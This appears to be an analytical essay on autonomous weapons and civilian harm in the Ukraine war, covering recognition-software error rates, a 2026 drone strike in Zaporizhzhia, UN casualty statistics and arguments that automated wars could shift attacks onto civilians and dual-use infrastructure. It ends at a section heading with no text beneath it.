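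Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, but much of that conduct looks innocent. A lookout can look like anyone standing at a window, and a person reporting troop positions can look like anyone using a telephone. When in doubt, an attacker is legally required to treat a person as a civilian. Wood therefore suggests a cautious rule for places where fighters wear no uniform: the machine should hold its fire until somebody visibly uses a weapon. That would protect most bystanders but miss lookouts, couriers and people who lay mines.

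An enemy would soon learn such a rule. If the machine ignores people who carry no visible weapon, soldiers will wrap their rifles in blankets. If it attacks anybody in a particular camouflage pattern, they will wear another, or put the old one on dummies. The law forbids soldiers to pretend to surrender and then attack, but some will try it anyway. Each time a trick works, the other side has a reason to loosen its software's restraints. The people harmed as a result will include civilians whose long-handled tools, wrapped in blankets, are mistaken for rifles.

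Disguise adds to a more general problem with recognition software. As Kramer explains, the software finds its own rules in the example pictures it learns from, so nobody can fully predict what it will do with a new scene. Developers can collect thousands of pictures of soldiers in clean uniforms, but they will have fewer of a soldier caked in mud with a civilian coat over his armour, or of a villager in a surplus army jacket carrying a spade. A score of 95 per cent on test pictures applies to scenes like those in the test, and accuracy may be much lower in the first snow of winter.

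### How the number of civilians changes the result

The same fairly low error rate can have very different results in different places. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a recogniser flags 95 per cent of the soldiers it sees and 2 per cent of the civilians.

| Invented place | Soldiers | Civilians | Soldiers flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of everybody flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
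| Town | 50 | 950 | 47.5 | 19 | 29% |
| Emptied front | 50 | 10 | 47.5 | 0.2 | 0.4% |

In the town, the software flags about 67 people, and 19 of them are civilians. At the front, from which most inhabitants have fled, it would take on average five such scenes to flag a single civilian. The software is identical in both places. In general, the share of civilians among the people flagged is

$$\frac{fk}{r + fk}$$

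where $r$ is the fraction of soldiers that the software flags, $f$ is the fraction of civilians that it flags, and $k$ is the number of civilians present for each soldier. In the town $k$ is 19, and at the front it is 0.2. To bring the share in the town down to 1 per cent with $r$ unchanged, developers would have to reduce $f$ from 2 per cent to about 0.05 per cent, or one civilian in 2,000.

An army could instead set the software to flag only the clearest cases. With this stricter threshold, it might flag 60 per cent of the soldiers and 0.1 per cent of the civilians. In the town, that would mean 30 soldiers and about one civilian, so civilians would drop to 3 per cent of the people flagged. But the software would miss the other 20 soldiers, which a commander under attack may not accept.

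Arkin's patient robot could also take a second look before it fires. This helps when the new picture contains new information, for example because the woman with the broom has started to sweep. But software that took the broom for a rifle the first time will probably do so again from the same angle a second later, so the errors in the two looks will seldom be independent. If they were, only 0.04 per cent of civilians would be flagged twice, and the share in the town would fall below 1 per cent.

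The law sets no percentage that separates a lawful attack from an unlawful one. But a commander who knows that 29 per cent of the people his weapon will attack are civilians can hardly claim to have resolved his doubts about each of them. He would expect to kill two civilians for every five soldiers, and killing a single infantryman rarely brings much military advantage. Letting the weapon attack everybody it flags in the town would therefore almost certainly be unlawful. At the emptied front, the risk to civilians might be tolerable.

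Soldiers who are out of combat would still be in danger there. Suppose that five of the 50 have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A recogniser that detects only uniforms and weapons may flag nearly all 50, because they are all soldiers. About 10 per cent of the people it flags would then be people nobody is allowed to attack, even though the software has made almost no mistakes in identifying soldiers.

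### How often do machines and people get it wrong?

Measured values of $r$ and $f$ are hard to find. The Ukrainian defence ministry's detection figure for its Avengers software covers only equipment. No public test from 2025 or 2026 appears to show how often software mistakes civilians for soldiers under battlefield conditions. Wood's claim that machines can recognise uniforms rests on publications from 2016 and 2020, so it cannot show how reliably the drones of 2026 distinguish soldiers from civilians.

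People make such mistakes too. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* discusses two American cases. In 1999 aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which planners had mistaken for a Yugoslav military agency. In 1994 fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two American helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. The planners had time to check a fixed target, but the pilots had to identify moving aircraft quickly. According to the article, autonomous weapons cannot yet handle engagements as uncertain as the pilots'.

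Such cases do not give a human error rate, because nobody has counted the similar targets that people identified correctly. A fair comparison would test software and trained crews on the same scenes, including wounded soldiers, armed civilians and men with spades, and count both the soldiers each missed and the civilians each flagged as soldiers. In the town described earlier, a sniper who wrongly shot 2 per cent of the civilians he saw would do as much harm as the software. But a soldier on the ground can call out, follow the person or ask a neighbour. Soldiers also differ from one another, whereas 1,000 drones with the same software will all tend to make the same mistake, though one update can correct them all.

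Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, discusses two standards for how well a machine must tell soldiers from civilians. The philosopher Robert Sparrow demands perfection, because we expect human soldiers not to target civilians. Lewis objects that soldiers in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen did not meet that standard. He prefers a test from two other philosophers, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare weapons with bridges and medicines, whose risks society accepts because they do good overall. They add that an army may not protect its own soldiers by shifting danger onto the people who live where it fights. Under their test, an autonomous weapon would have to pose no more risk to civilians than a human soldier would in the same setting.

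This seems the better test, but it requires the comparison that nobody has published. It also covers only the risk per attack ($h$ in the formula for civilian harm), not the number of attacks.

Lewis concluded that the commonly feared risks of autonomous weapons, including a failure to tell soldiers from civilians, are low in practice because armies use weapons within a larger system of planning, rules and testing. A weapon that can tell a missile from an airliner, but not an insurgent from a man carrying a gun for self-defence, should be approved only for the first task. He saw more danger in poor training data, software that changes after testing, and lost contact with an operator who might have noticed a problem. He also warned against overconfidence. In Iraq in 2003, the Patriot air-defence system classified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and recommended an attack. The operator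 approved it despite having information that the object was not a missile, and the pilot died.

Lewis cites Afghanistan as an example of how the larger system can protect civilians. The international force there changed its planning and guidance, spent more time observing normal life in an area, and positioned snipers in advance so that troops would need fewer bombs. Its soldiers then had fewer decisions to make under pressure, and the force caused fewer civilian casualties over time. An earlier study by CNA (2018) had concluded that controlling only the final decision to fire would not protect civilians adequately.

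Lewis's low estimate of the risk depends on the larger system working as intended. He was writing about armed forces like the American ones, which took an average of seven and a half years to bring a new system from first analysis to first availability. The war in Ukraine has made much faster development cycles normal, and Russia has done some of its testing over an inhabited city.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

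On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. It was a Molniya, a cheap, mass-produced fixed-wing model, flying in a group of about six. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had tried to run, and two men whom The Insider names as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

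Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage told Kramer that no pilot had been steering the drone. In their account, people in the Russian forces chose the petrol station and programmed the drone to fly there. People had also decided in advance what kinds of objects its software should look for. Once the drone got close, the software chose the exact target, most likely a propane tank. If the account is right, the drone was an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition, though it could choose only among certain objects at a single site.

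The investigators reached this conclusion partly because the drones that struck the city carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group on 6 July sent no radio signals. The computer was a Jetson Orin, a module that the American company Nvidia sells to students and developers for a few hundred dollars. Its contents were not encrypted, and the investigators found pictures of the terrain, which would let the drone follow its route by landmarks, and code that specified the types of object it had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

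The code is the most important of these findings. As with the V2U, a missing antenna alone does not prove that a drone chooses its own target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* makes the same point. But the published descriptions of the code come from the Ukrainian side. Reporters saw the remains of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules inside them were its own. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the original newspaper report does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar, who had earlier studied Russia's V2U drone, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. According to Rzeczpospolita, her judgement depends on the findings being correct. The Ukrainian account seems probable but has not yet been independently confirmed.

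Press reports say that the drone chose its own target at the petrol station, most likely a propane tank, but hit the wall before reaching it. They do not say that it chose the people who died, or suggest that its software mistook a civilian for a soldier or a house for a tank. They also do not mention any function that would have made the drone turn away from people.

The immediate cause of the deaths was the drone's failure to fly over or around a building. A pilot with a working video link might have steered past it, or seen the people below and broken off. But pilots also crash, and the jamming that encourages armies to use autonomous drones might have cut the video link at that moment.

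Humans made the decision that put those people in danger. A petrol station can become a military objective if it supplies an army, but the published accounts contain no evidence that this one did. Local air-defence officials say Russia has aimed its autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks in the city and at military recruitment centres, and that the reason for these choices is unclear. Ukraine has tested an autonomous system of its own against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests by late August.

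If the station had no military use, the three deaths do not belong under $N \times h$, the toll of attacks on supposed military targets. In that case, a more accurate recogniser would not have prevented them, because it would have made the drone better at finding a propane tank next to an apartment building. People in Zaporizhzhia have since put up plastic sheets at odd angles around their propane tanks to stop the software from recognising them.

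## What have drones done to civilian deaths in Ukraine?

Drones have become one of the main causes of civilian death in Ukraine, and civilian casualties have risen every year since 2023 as both sides have launched more drones. Deaths remain well below the level of 2022, when Russian troops were fighting their way into cities. The war is the closest existing test of whether cheap, accurate, uncrewed weapons will spare civilians. It tests accuracy better than autonomy, because a person still chose the target in most of the drone attacks. In the Zaporizhzhia strike, however, software probably picked the exact target.

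### How the UN verifies casualties

Most of the figures come from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, part of the UN human rights office (OHCHR). The mission counts a death or injury only after its staff have verified it. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine* (2025) reports that, for a study of short-range drones, staff visited Kherson, Zolochiv and other places near the front and interviewed survivors, witnesses, medical staff and aid workers. They verified that these drones killed 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025. Global Issues' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) reports that 89 per cent of these casualties were in territory Ukraine controlled.

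All the totals are minimums, because verification takes time and the mission often raises a month's figure after first publishing it. Its count of deaths in July 2026, for example, rose from 437 to 448 within about two months.

The UN's counts of civilian deaths miss the most in places its monitors cannot reach. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's October update, *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), includes only 12 deaths in Russian-occupied territory. Russian authorities claimed at least 90 deaths there that month and 59 in Russia itself. The mission could not verify the vast majority of these claims because it has no access to these areas and few independent sources. Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026) adds that public information from the occupied areas is becoming scarcer.

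The gap could be large. If the Russian claims were accurate and included the 12 verified deaths, the October toll in both countries would be 509 instead of the UN's 372. But the claims refer to "people", some of whom may not have been civilians, and Russia has a reason to exaggerate the harm Ukraine does. The UN figures are good evidence of civilian harm from Russian weapons in government-held Ukraine, but much weaker evidence of civilian harm from Ukrainian weapons on the other side of the front.

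### The rise since 2023

| Period | All civilians killed | All civilians injured | Killed by short-range drones | Injured by short-range drones |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022, from 24 February | about 8,460 | about 12,700 | – | – |
| 2023 | 1,974 | 6,651 | – | – |
| 2024 | 2,088 | 9,138 | 226 | 1,528 |
| 2025 | 2,514 | 12,142 | 580 | 3,295 |
| January–October 2026 | 2,957 | 17,218 | 775 | 4,729 |

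The totals for 2023 to 2025 come from OHCHR's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* for December 2025. The 2022 figures are the running total since the invasion, 17,994 killed and 57,854 injured (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026), minus the totals for the later years. The drone figures for 2024 and 2025 appear in Censor.NET's *Civilian casualties in Ukraine rose by 49% in March compared with February* (2026).

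The 2026 drone columns add four monthly UN figures to the half-year total in Farge (2026), *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks*. Short-range drones killed 418 civilians and injured 2,437 from January to June, up from 218 killed and 1,511 injured in the same months of 2025. They caused 821 casualties in July, the most in any month of the war, but the number fell to 448 in October. The UN mission thinks a temporary local ceasefire near Oleshky may partly explain the lower toll in Kherson region, where drones had been especially dangerous.

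Total casualties in the first ten months of 2026 were 63 per cent higher than in the same period of 2025. Deaths rose by 39 per cent, from 2,127 to 2,957, so most of the additional casualties were injuries. The mission had not published its November figures by 3 December. That day, Interfax-Ukraine cited official reports of at least 33 deaths from three days of attacks on Kyiv, Kharkiv and Zaporizhzhia.

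The UN's breakdown for October shows that short-range drones are only part of the problem:

| Weapon, October 2026 | Killed | Injured | Share of all casualties |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Long-range missiles and drones | 177 | 1,108 | 55% |
| Short-range drones | 68 | 380 | 19% |
| Glide bombs | 92 | 331 | 18% |
| Everything else, including artillery and mines | 35 | 162 | 8% |

Glide bombs are ordinary aircraft bombs fitted with wings and a guidance kit that let the aircraft release them from a safe distance. They carry far more explosive than short-range drones, and about 22 per cent of the people they hurt in October died, compared with 15 per cent for short-range drones. A single attack can also kill many more people. On 2 November, bombs hit a school in Komyshuvakha, including an underground shelter, where people had gathered to receive aid. Ukrainian authorities put the death toll at 72,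 according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026), and the mission has confirmed that dozens of the dead were civilians.

These categories group weapons by range and type, not by whether a drone has guidance software, so they cannot show how many people AI-guided drones have killed.

### Have drones replaced deadlier weapons?

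Defenders of drones can argue that many more people might have died since 2022 if armies had kept fighting with massed artillery and assaults on cities. About 8,460 civilians died in the ten months of war in 2022 (the first row of the yearly table), nearly three times as many as in the first ten months of 2026. In April 2022 alone, 842 died, according to OHCHR's update for May 2026.

But other things besides drone use changed after the first weeks of the invasion. Russian troops had withdrawn from the area around Kyiv by early April 2022, the front later slowed, and many residents left the areas near it. Civilian deaths had already fallen to 1,974 in 2023, before short-range drones became a leading cause of civilian casualties. The yearly totals also don't separate artillery from other weapons, so we can't tell from them how many of the deaths in 2022 came from shelling or how many lives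 a shift to drones has saved since.

However, more civilians were injured in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2022. About 40 per cent of the casualties the UN verified for 2022 were deaths, compared with 15 per cent in 2026. Smaller warheads may explain some of the drop, since a short-range drone often wounds people whom a heavy shell would have killed. Monitors may also have missed more injuries in 2022, when it was harder to reach hospitals in besieged or occupied cities.

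Recent monthly figures suggest that drones have added to the civilian casualties from artillery rather than replaced them. Shelling and rocket fire killed 43 civilians and injured 165 in December 2025, or 20 per cent of all casualties. In June 2026 they killed 27 and injured 171, according to OHCHR, or about 9 per cent. Artillery casualties fell only from 208 to 198, so the share shrank mainly because other weapons hurt more people. Over the same six months, monthly casualties from short-range drones rose from 314 to 677, although comparing a winter month with a summer month may exaggerate the trend. Shelling also remained frequent. ACLED's *Ukraine war situation update* (2026), from a group that collects data on armed conflicts, counted 288 shelling events and 1,105 air and drone strikes in one week of July 2026.

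The figures for 2024 and 2025 also fit better with drones adding to civilian deaths than with drones replacing other weapons. Short-range drones killed 354 more civilians in 2025 than in 2024, and deaths from other weapons rose slightly, from 1,862 to 1,934. If drones had been replacing those weapons, the deaths they caused should have fallen. This doesn't prove that drones saved nobody, because Russia might have fired more shells if it had had fewer drones.

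Drones may still cause very little civilian harm per launch. Calculating the rate for short-range drones requires knowing how many Russia launches, including the many it aims at soldiers. If it had launched a million in 2025, an invented figure, the year's 3,875 civilian casualties would be about four per 1,000 drones. In the formula for civilian harm, $h$ would be tiny and $N$ enormous. A cheap weapon also makes it worthwhile to attack targets that did not justify an artillery barrage, such as a single car on a village road.

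### The pilot can see the target

Human pilots steered most of the short-range drones in the UN's figures by live video. These attacks therefore used an accurate weapon and had a person in the loop, the two safeguards that people most often propose for autonomous weapons.

On 4 April 2026, short-range drones struck a market in Nikopol, a city near the front, killing five civilians and injuring at least 26. Three days later, a drone strike on a city bus killed four people and injured 17. Danielle Bell, who heads the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, said that half of the civilians who died near the front in March were older people, and that drones had hit some of them as they went to collect their pensions or worked in their gardens. In the mission's *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026), she says that many people who fled these areas describe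 feeling "hunted" while shopping, cycling or walking their dogs.

A live video feed does not prove that every such attack was deliberate. The video can break up near the ground, and because both armies use civilian cars, a pilot may mistake a family's car for a military one. Some victims may have been bystanders near a lawful target. The casualty statistics do not separate these cases. Farge notes that both sides deny targeting civilians.

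Mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though. The UN human rights office has documented drones that pursued their victims and struck ambulances, according to the aid organisation Humanity & Inclusion (2026). In May 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, which is separate from the monitoring mission, concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson region were war crimes and amounted to murder as a crime against humanity.

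Deliberate attacks on civilians count under $D$, and greater accuracy does not reduce $D$. A person in the loop protects civilians only if that person wants to spare them or fears punishment for not doing so.

One argument for autonomy is that a drone programmed to attack only tanks and artillery would ignore a woman collecting her pension, even if the crew that launched it was willing to attack her. That would be an improvement over some human pilots. But the army that uses the drone also chooses what it can attack, so commanders who tolerate attacks on buses could add buses to the list.

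During the ceasefire near Oleshky, the UN mission documented no civilian casualties from attacks anywhere in Kherson region, which shows how much such casualties depend on the orders crews receive. Mines continued to kill or injure people, because a mine stays active until it explodes or somebody clears it.

### Civilian harm per long-range drone

The harm per long-range drone can be roughly calculated because Ukraine's air force publishes a daily tally of Russian launches. OBOZ.UA's *Россия пытается продавить Киев катализацией террора* (2026) gives monthly totals and the number that Ukraine stopped. The table combines these with the UN's casualty figures, which come from Interfax-Ukraine's *UN mission reports highest monthly number of civilian deaths and injuries* (2026) for July, and from RBC-Ukraine (2026) and LB.ua (2026) for August and September.

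| Month, 2026 | Drones launched | Drones not stopped | Civilians killed | Civilians injured | Casualties per 1,000 launched | Casualties per drone not stopped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| May | 8,150 | 508 | 115 | 803 | 113 | 1.8 |
| June | 5,749 | 460 | 126 | 907 | 180 | 2.2 |
| July | 4,515 | 442 | 183 | 967 | 255 | 2.6 |
| August | 5,004 | 697 | 194 | 1,077 | 254 | 1.8 |
| September | 6,438 | 863 | 165 | 1,119 | 199 | 1.5 |
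| October | 6,076 | 782 | 177 | 1,108 | 211 | 1.6 |

The two rates overstate the harm from drones alone, because the UN counts long-range missiles and drones together. Missiles do much of the damage. In one night's attack in June, Russia launched 656 drones and 73 missiles, and 33 of each reached their targets, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Civilian casualty figures in 2026 are approximately 20% higher* (2026). That is about 5 per cent of the drones and 45 per cent of the missiles.

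Missiles could account for the whole rise in casualties per 1,000 drones between June and July. Humanity & Inclusion (2025) attributed 883 civilian casualties to about 540 missiles in the third quarter of 2025, about 1.6 per missile. Russia launched at least 429 missiles in July 2026, more than twice as many as in June. At the 2025 rate, they would have caused about 700 of July's 1,150 casualties, leaving about 100 casualties per 1,000 drones. For June, the same calculation leaves at least 119. It is hard to repeat for later months because Ukraine stopped publishing exact missile numbers in August, as Deutschlandfunk's *Juli war tödlichster Monat für Zivilisten in Ukraine seit Jahren* (2026) reports.

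The launch counts are uncertain too. They include decoys, which Russia sends to distract air defences. For November, OBOZ.UA gives a count of 5,990 drones, while *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) gives 6,421.

Comparisons between years are rougher still. Long-range weapons caused 2,971 civilian casualties from January to November 2024 and 4,768 in the same months of 2025, an increase of 60 per cent, according to UNN. Casualties per weapon therefore fell if Russia launched over 60 per cent more weapons. It very probably did, since the UN mission found ten times as many missile strikes and long-range drone attacks in June 2025 as in June 2024, as Odessa Journal (2025) reports. If launches had grown tenfold over the whole period, casualties per weapon would have fallen by 84 per cent.

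The rate of civilian casualties per drone launched probably rose again between 2025 and 2026. From May to October 2026, Russia launched an average of about 6,000 drones a month, with 193 civilian casualties per 1,000 drones. There were fewer casualties in 2025, so the rate would have been as high only if Russia had launched no more than about 2,200 drones a month, which seems unlikely. Even in August 2025, the quietest month since May, Russia launched more than 500 drones and missiles on each of three nights, according to Good Morning America.

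### What else could explain the figures?

Much of the change during 2026 came from more drones getting past Ukraine's air defences and reaching cities. The share that got through rose from 6 per cent in May to 13 per cent in October. Over those months, casualties per drone launched nearly doubled, but casualties per drone that got through fell slightly. The rise in casualties per launch therefore does not necessarily mean that the drones became less accurate or their planners more ruthless.

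One reason is speed. In the last week of November, nearly 60 per cent of the drones that Russia launched were jet-powered. *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* (UA.News) reports that Ukraine stopped 77 per cent of those and 91 per cent of the slower types, so a jet-powered drone was about two and a half times as likely to get through. *Russian drones flew nearly half of Earth's circumference over Kyiv* (Rannou, 2026) reports an analysis that counted more than 630 drones over the capital between 1 August and 20 October, twice as many as a year earlier. Falling debris from drones that Ukraine stops can also kill people below.

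The choice of targets matters at least as much. Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026) reports that Russia's defence ministry claims to have shot down about 19,000 Ukrainian drones in October. Russian authorities reported 461 casualties inside Russia that month, which would be about 24 per 1,000 drones shot down, far below the 211 per 1,000 launched for Russian attacks on Ukraine. Neither Russian figure has been independently confirmed, and the Ukrainian toll includes victims of missiles. Owl Insight describes most Ukrainian targets as industrial and economic, such as refineries and chemical plants. A drone that misses a refinery is less likely to hit a home than one that misses a substation in a city.

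Near the front, by contrast, evacuation lowers the casualty figures. If half the inhabitants of a district leave and the number of casualties stays the same, the risk to each person who remains has doubled. The rise in casualties from short-range drones may therefore understate how much more dangerous life has become for people who still live there. Low casualties in a village that nearly everybody has fled are also not evidence that drones spare civilians.

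### Life within range of the drones

Soldiers call the strip on both sides of the front a kill zone, because drones are likely to see and strike anything that moves there. Civilians still live in parts of it. The UN's casualty totals include civilians killed or injured by attacks and mines, but leave out indirect harm, $I$, such as the death of a man who has a heart attack where no ambulance can reach him.

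Families leaving a village in the kill zone have to travel on roads that drones can reach. Frontliner points out that this stretch can grow longer as the fighting comes closer, so people who wait face a more dangerous journey than those who leave early. Air-raid alerts are little help to drivers because they cover a wide area and don't show whether a particular road is safe for the next ten minutes. UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026) reports that an older woman who got out of Preobrazhenka, a village in Zaporizhzhia region, told UN monitors that there were drones everywhere and she did not know where to hide.

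Ambulances and aid convoys have to use the same roads. Humanity & Inclusion reports attacks on evacuation buses and aid warehouses in Kherson, Sumy and Zaporizhzhia. Each attack may also discourage others from travelling. If a drone destroys one of a district's two ambulances and the remaining crew stops driving by day, the district has no ambulance service during daylight.

Communities have covered some roads with anti-drone nets, and patrols try to shoot drones down. People may depend on trains where roads are too dangerous, but OHCHR reported that attacks on railways affected at least 14 regions in March 2026. Further from the front, strikes on power stations cut off heat and sometimes water. No public total shows how many people have died because they could not leave, reach a doctor or keep warm.

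## If machines do the fighting, what would each side attack?

Two automated forces might fight over empty fields or open sea without harming either population, but the battle would end the war only if the government whose machines lost accepted the result. Governments usually give in when continuing would bring losses they are unwilling to bear, and losing a drone matters much less to them than losing a soldier. An attacker who wants concessions may therefore attack targets whose loss hurts more, such as the factories that build the drones, the power stations that supply those factories, or the people who live nearby.

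### Why destroyed machines may not settle a war

The political scientist Erik Gartzke developed this argument in *Blood and robots* (2019). He starts by asking why states fight at all, since most wars end in a settlement that both sides would be better off agreeing to beforehand. They often can't, because they disagree about who would win and how much each would endure, and both have reasons to exaggerate. Fighting reduces the disagreement because battles show who is stronger, and a state that keeps fighting despite heavy losses shows how much it cares about the outcome.

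Machines weaken that second kind of evidence. A state that sends 1,000 drones into battle shows that it can afford them, but not that it would sacrifice 1,000 people. Their loss is also fairly predictable, because the state bought them to lose in place of soldiers. Gartzke therefore expects automated wars to be more frequent, longer and less decisive.

He then supposes that one side's machines defeat the other's. If the stakes are small, the loser may make concessions. Otherwise it can refuse, build more machines or look for allies. It can also attack targets other than the enemy's machines. An enemy that spends heavily to keep its own people off the battlefield is probably sensitive to deaths, so the loser can guess that killing people would hurt it.

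The winner also has reasons to attack more targets. If it leaves the loser's factories standing, it may face a new and better force a year later, so it is tempted to destroy them. But even a government with no machines or factories can keep refusing the winner's demands. In Gartzke's view, the winner must then either offer generous terms or start hurting people.

The pressure to attack other targets is greater when only one side has machines. Fighters who cannot reach enemy soldiers must give up or attack other targets, such as the enemy's leaders, supply lines, allies or civilians. Gartzke recalls that the United States withdrew from Somalia after a warlord's forces killed 18 Americans. Those Americans were soldiers, so the case shows only that deaths can lead a government to withdraw when it would have replaced lost equipment and stayed.

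Gartzke's main historical example is the Second World War. Britain and the United States built bombers partly to avoid another slaughter in the trenches, and hoped to hit precise military and industrial targets. When their crews could not hit those targets, they bombed cities. Modern drones are far more accurate, but Gartzke replies that accuracy doesn't stop an attacker from choosing to kill civilians. He also argues that Japan fought on after losing most of its military and industrial power, and surrendered only after two atomic bombs. That example is weaker, because the Soviet Union declared war on Japan in the same week and historians still dispute which event mattered more.

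Gartzke accepts that losing machines can reveal some resolve if the machines are valuable. In a peer war, the losses could be expensive. At an assumed price of 500 dollars each, the seven million short-range drones that Ukraine's drone makers expected to produce in 2026 would cost 3.5 billion dollars. A government would notice that expense, but allies can help pay it, whereas deaths cannot be undone.

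### Moving the risk from soldiers to civilians

*Ghost in the Machine* (Ferguson, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from military history. Ferguson, an American army officer and historian, disagrees with those who would shrink the army because they believe machines can replace soldiers. He argues that an enemy who cannot destroy the weapons used against him will look for the people behind them, including engineers and factory workers as well as operators. As an example, he cites a suspected Russian plot to assassinate the head of a German company that was supplying arms to Ukraine. American and German intelligence agencies foiled the plot in 2024.

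Ferguson also thinks automated wars would be harder to stop. When soldiers die, voters may press their government to make peace, but they have less reason to when the losses are drones. He adds that the machines might fight to a stalemate, after which governments would send in large numbers of people anyway.

Some of Ferguson's evidence is ambiguous. Before American troops massacred between 350 and 500 Vietnamese civilians at My Lai in 1968, mines, booby traps and snipers had killed four men in their company and wounded 38. Ferguson infers that people who cannot strike back at a hidden enemy may turn on civilians. That is plausible, but the killers at My Lai were frightened, angry soldiers inside a village, and an automated force would have kept such soldiers out. He also notes that Islamist violence against African civilians more than doubled between 2018 and 2021, a period that included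 American air strikes and a withdrawal of troops from Somalia, but many other things could explain that rise.

### When have states attacked civilians?

Earlier wars offer a partial test. *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (Downes, 2006) analysed wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and found two conditions that help explain deliberate attacks on civilians. One is a long war of attrition, in which a state becomes desperate to win and to save its own soldiers' lives. The other is a plan to annex territory, because the attacker may see the inhabitants as a military threat and future rebels.

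*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) also found that states killed more civilians in long wars, in wars of attrition and in pursuit of expansive aims. Signing the Hague or Geneva Conventions made no detectable difference. Democracy does not seem to offer much protection either. *Restraint or Propellant* (Downes, 2007) found that democracies were more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 non-combatants, and that they killed more civilians when fighting wars of attrition.

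One of Downes's main cases is the British blockade of Germany in the First World War, which restricted food supplies. The historian Hew Strachan objects, in *Victims of War* (2008), that Downes blames the blockade for all of Germany's food shortages, although the German government also took workers off farms and distributed food badly. Strachan also thinks Downes relies too heavily on a single explanation, and that democracies have attacked civilians partly because they believed a suffering population would overthrow its rulers. These objections cast doubt on how much the blockade achieved and why Britain chose it, but they do not refute the statistical link with attrition.

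Downes's findings support only part of Gartzke's argument. Gartzke warns that battlefield losses could hurt too little to make the enemy give in, whereas Downes found that states attack civilians when their own losses become too painful. A government that was losing only machines would be less desperate to save its soldiers, but it could still be desperate to avoid defeat.

Much of the danger to civilians therefore depends on how long the war lasts and what it is about. If jamming and mass production lead to years of stalemate, past wars give good reason to expect attacks on civilians. An attempt to annex land would add to the danger, whether soldiers or robots did the fighting. A short war over a limited dispute would be less dangerous. These statistics include no wars between two automated forces, so applying them to one is an inference.

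### What an automated force depends on

An attacker can cause a great deal of harm to civilians without intending to, because most of what keeps an automated force running also serves civilians.

| What the force needs | What it does for the force | Who else depends on it or lives beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Factories | Make motors, batteries, electronics and explosives | Workers, neighbours and buyers of civilian goods |
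| Electricity | Powers factories, workshops and computers | Homes, hospitals, heating systems and water pumps |
| Communications | Carry orders, video and software updates | Telephone users, banks and ambulance services |
| Data centres | Store images and train recognition software | Hospitals, shops and government offices |
| Fuel and railways | Move machines and parts to the front | Travellers, farmers and people trying to leave |
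| Repair shops | Mend machines and adapt them to new jamming | Neighbours and civilian customers |
| Operators | Set tasks and watch the results | Residents of the buildings they work in |

The law of war has no separate category for such facilities, which engineers call dual-use. Additional Protocol I allows an attack on an object that makes an effective contribution to military action if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A power station that supplies an arms factory can meet that test even if most of its output goes to homes. The attack must still be proportionate, and the attacker must choose the less harmful method.

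Many of these facilities are in or near cities because factories need workers and heating plants have to be close to the buildings they heat. An army could move drone assembly to scattered workshops, which are harder to find and destroy, but that would put more military targets among homes. An army may also rent computing power in a neutral or allied country, so an attack on the data centres that train its drones could bring another state into the war.

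A thermal power plant in Yefremov, south of Moscow, shows how closely military and civilian uses can be connected. According to UA.News' *Ukrainian drones attacked a thermal power plant and a rocket fuel factory* (2026), the plant supplies heat and electricity to the city and its industry, including a synthetic rubber factory that makes an ingredient of solid fuel for Iskander ballistic missiles. Drones attacked the factory overnight on 26–27 November, and a large fire followed. Residents also heard explosions near the power plant, and then the city's heating went off. The regional governor said early reports showed no damage to infrastructure, so it is uncertain whether a drone hit the plant.

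A strike on the factory would stop production and mostly endanger the people who work there or live nearby. A strike on the power plant might also stop production, but it would leave a city without heating at the end of November. If the attacker can destroy the factory directly, attacking the power plant is much harder to justify.

Drones themselves need surprisingly little electricity. If the battery of a short-range drone holds 0.15 kilowatt-hours, a reasonable assumption, charging seven million of them once would take

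$$7{,}000{,}000 \times 0.15\ \text{kWh} \approx 1\ \text{GWh}$$

A large nuclear reactor generates that much in about an hour. Armies can also charge batteries from generators, which they can usually buy or seize more easily than civilians can. Cutting a region's power would therefore do little to ground existing drones. It could slow the factories, which need far more electricity, but homes, lifts and water pumps would lose power too.

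### The attacks on energy in Ukraine and Russia

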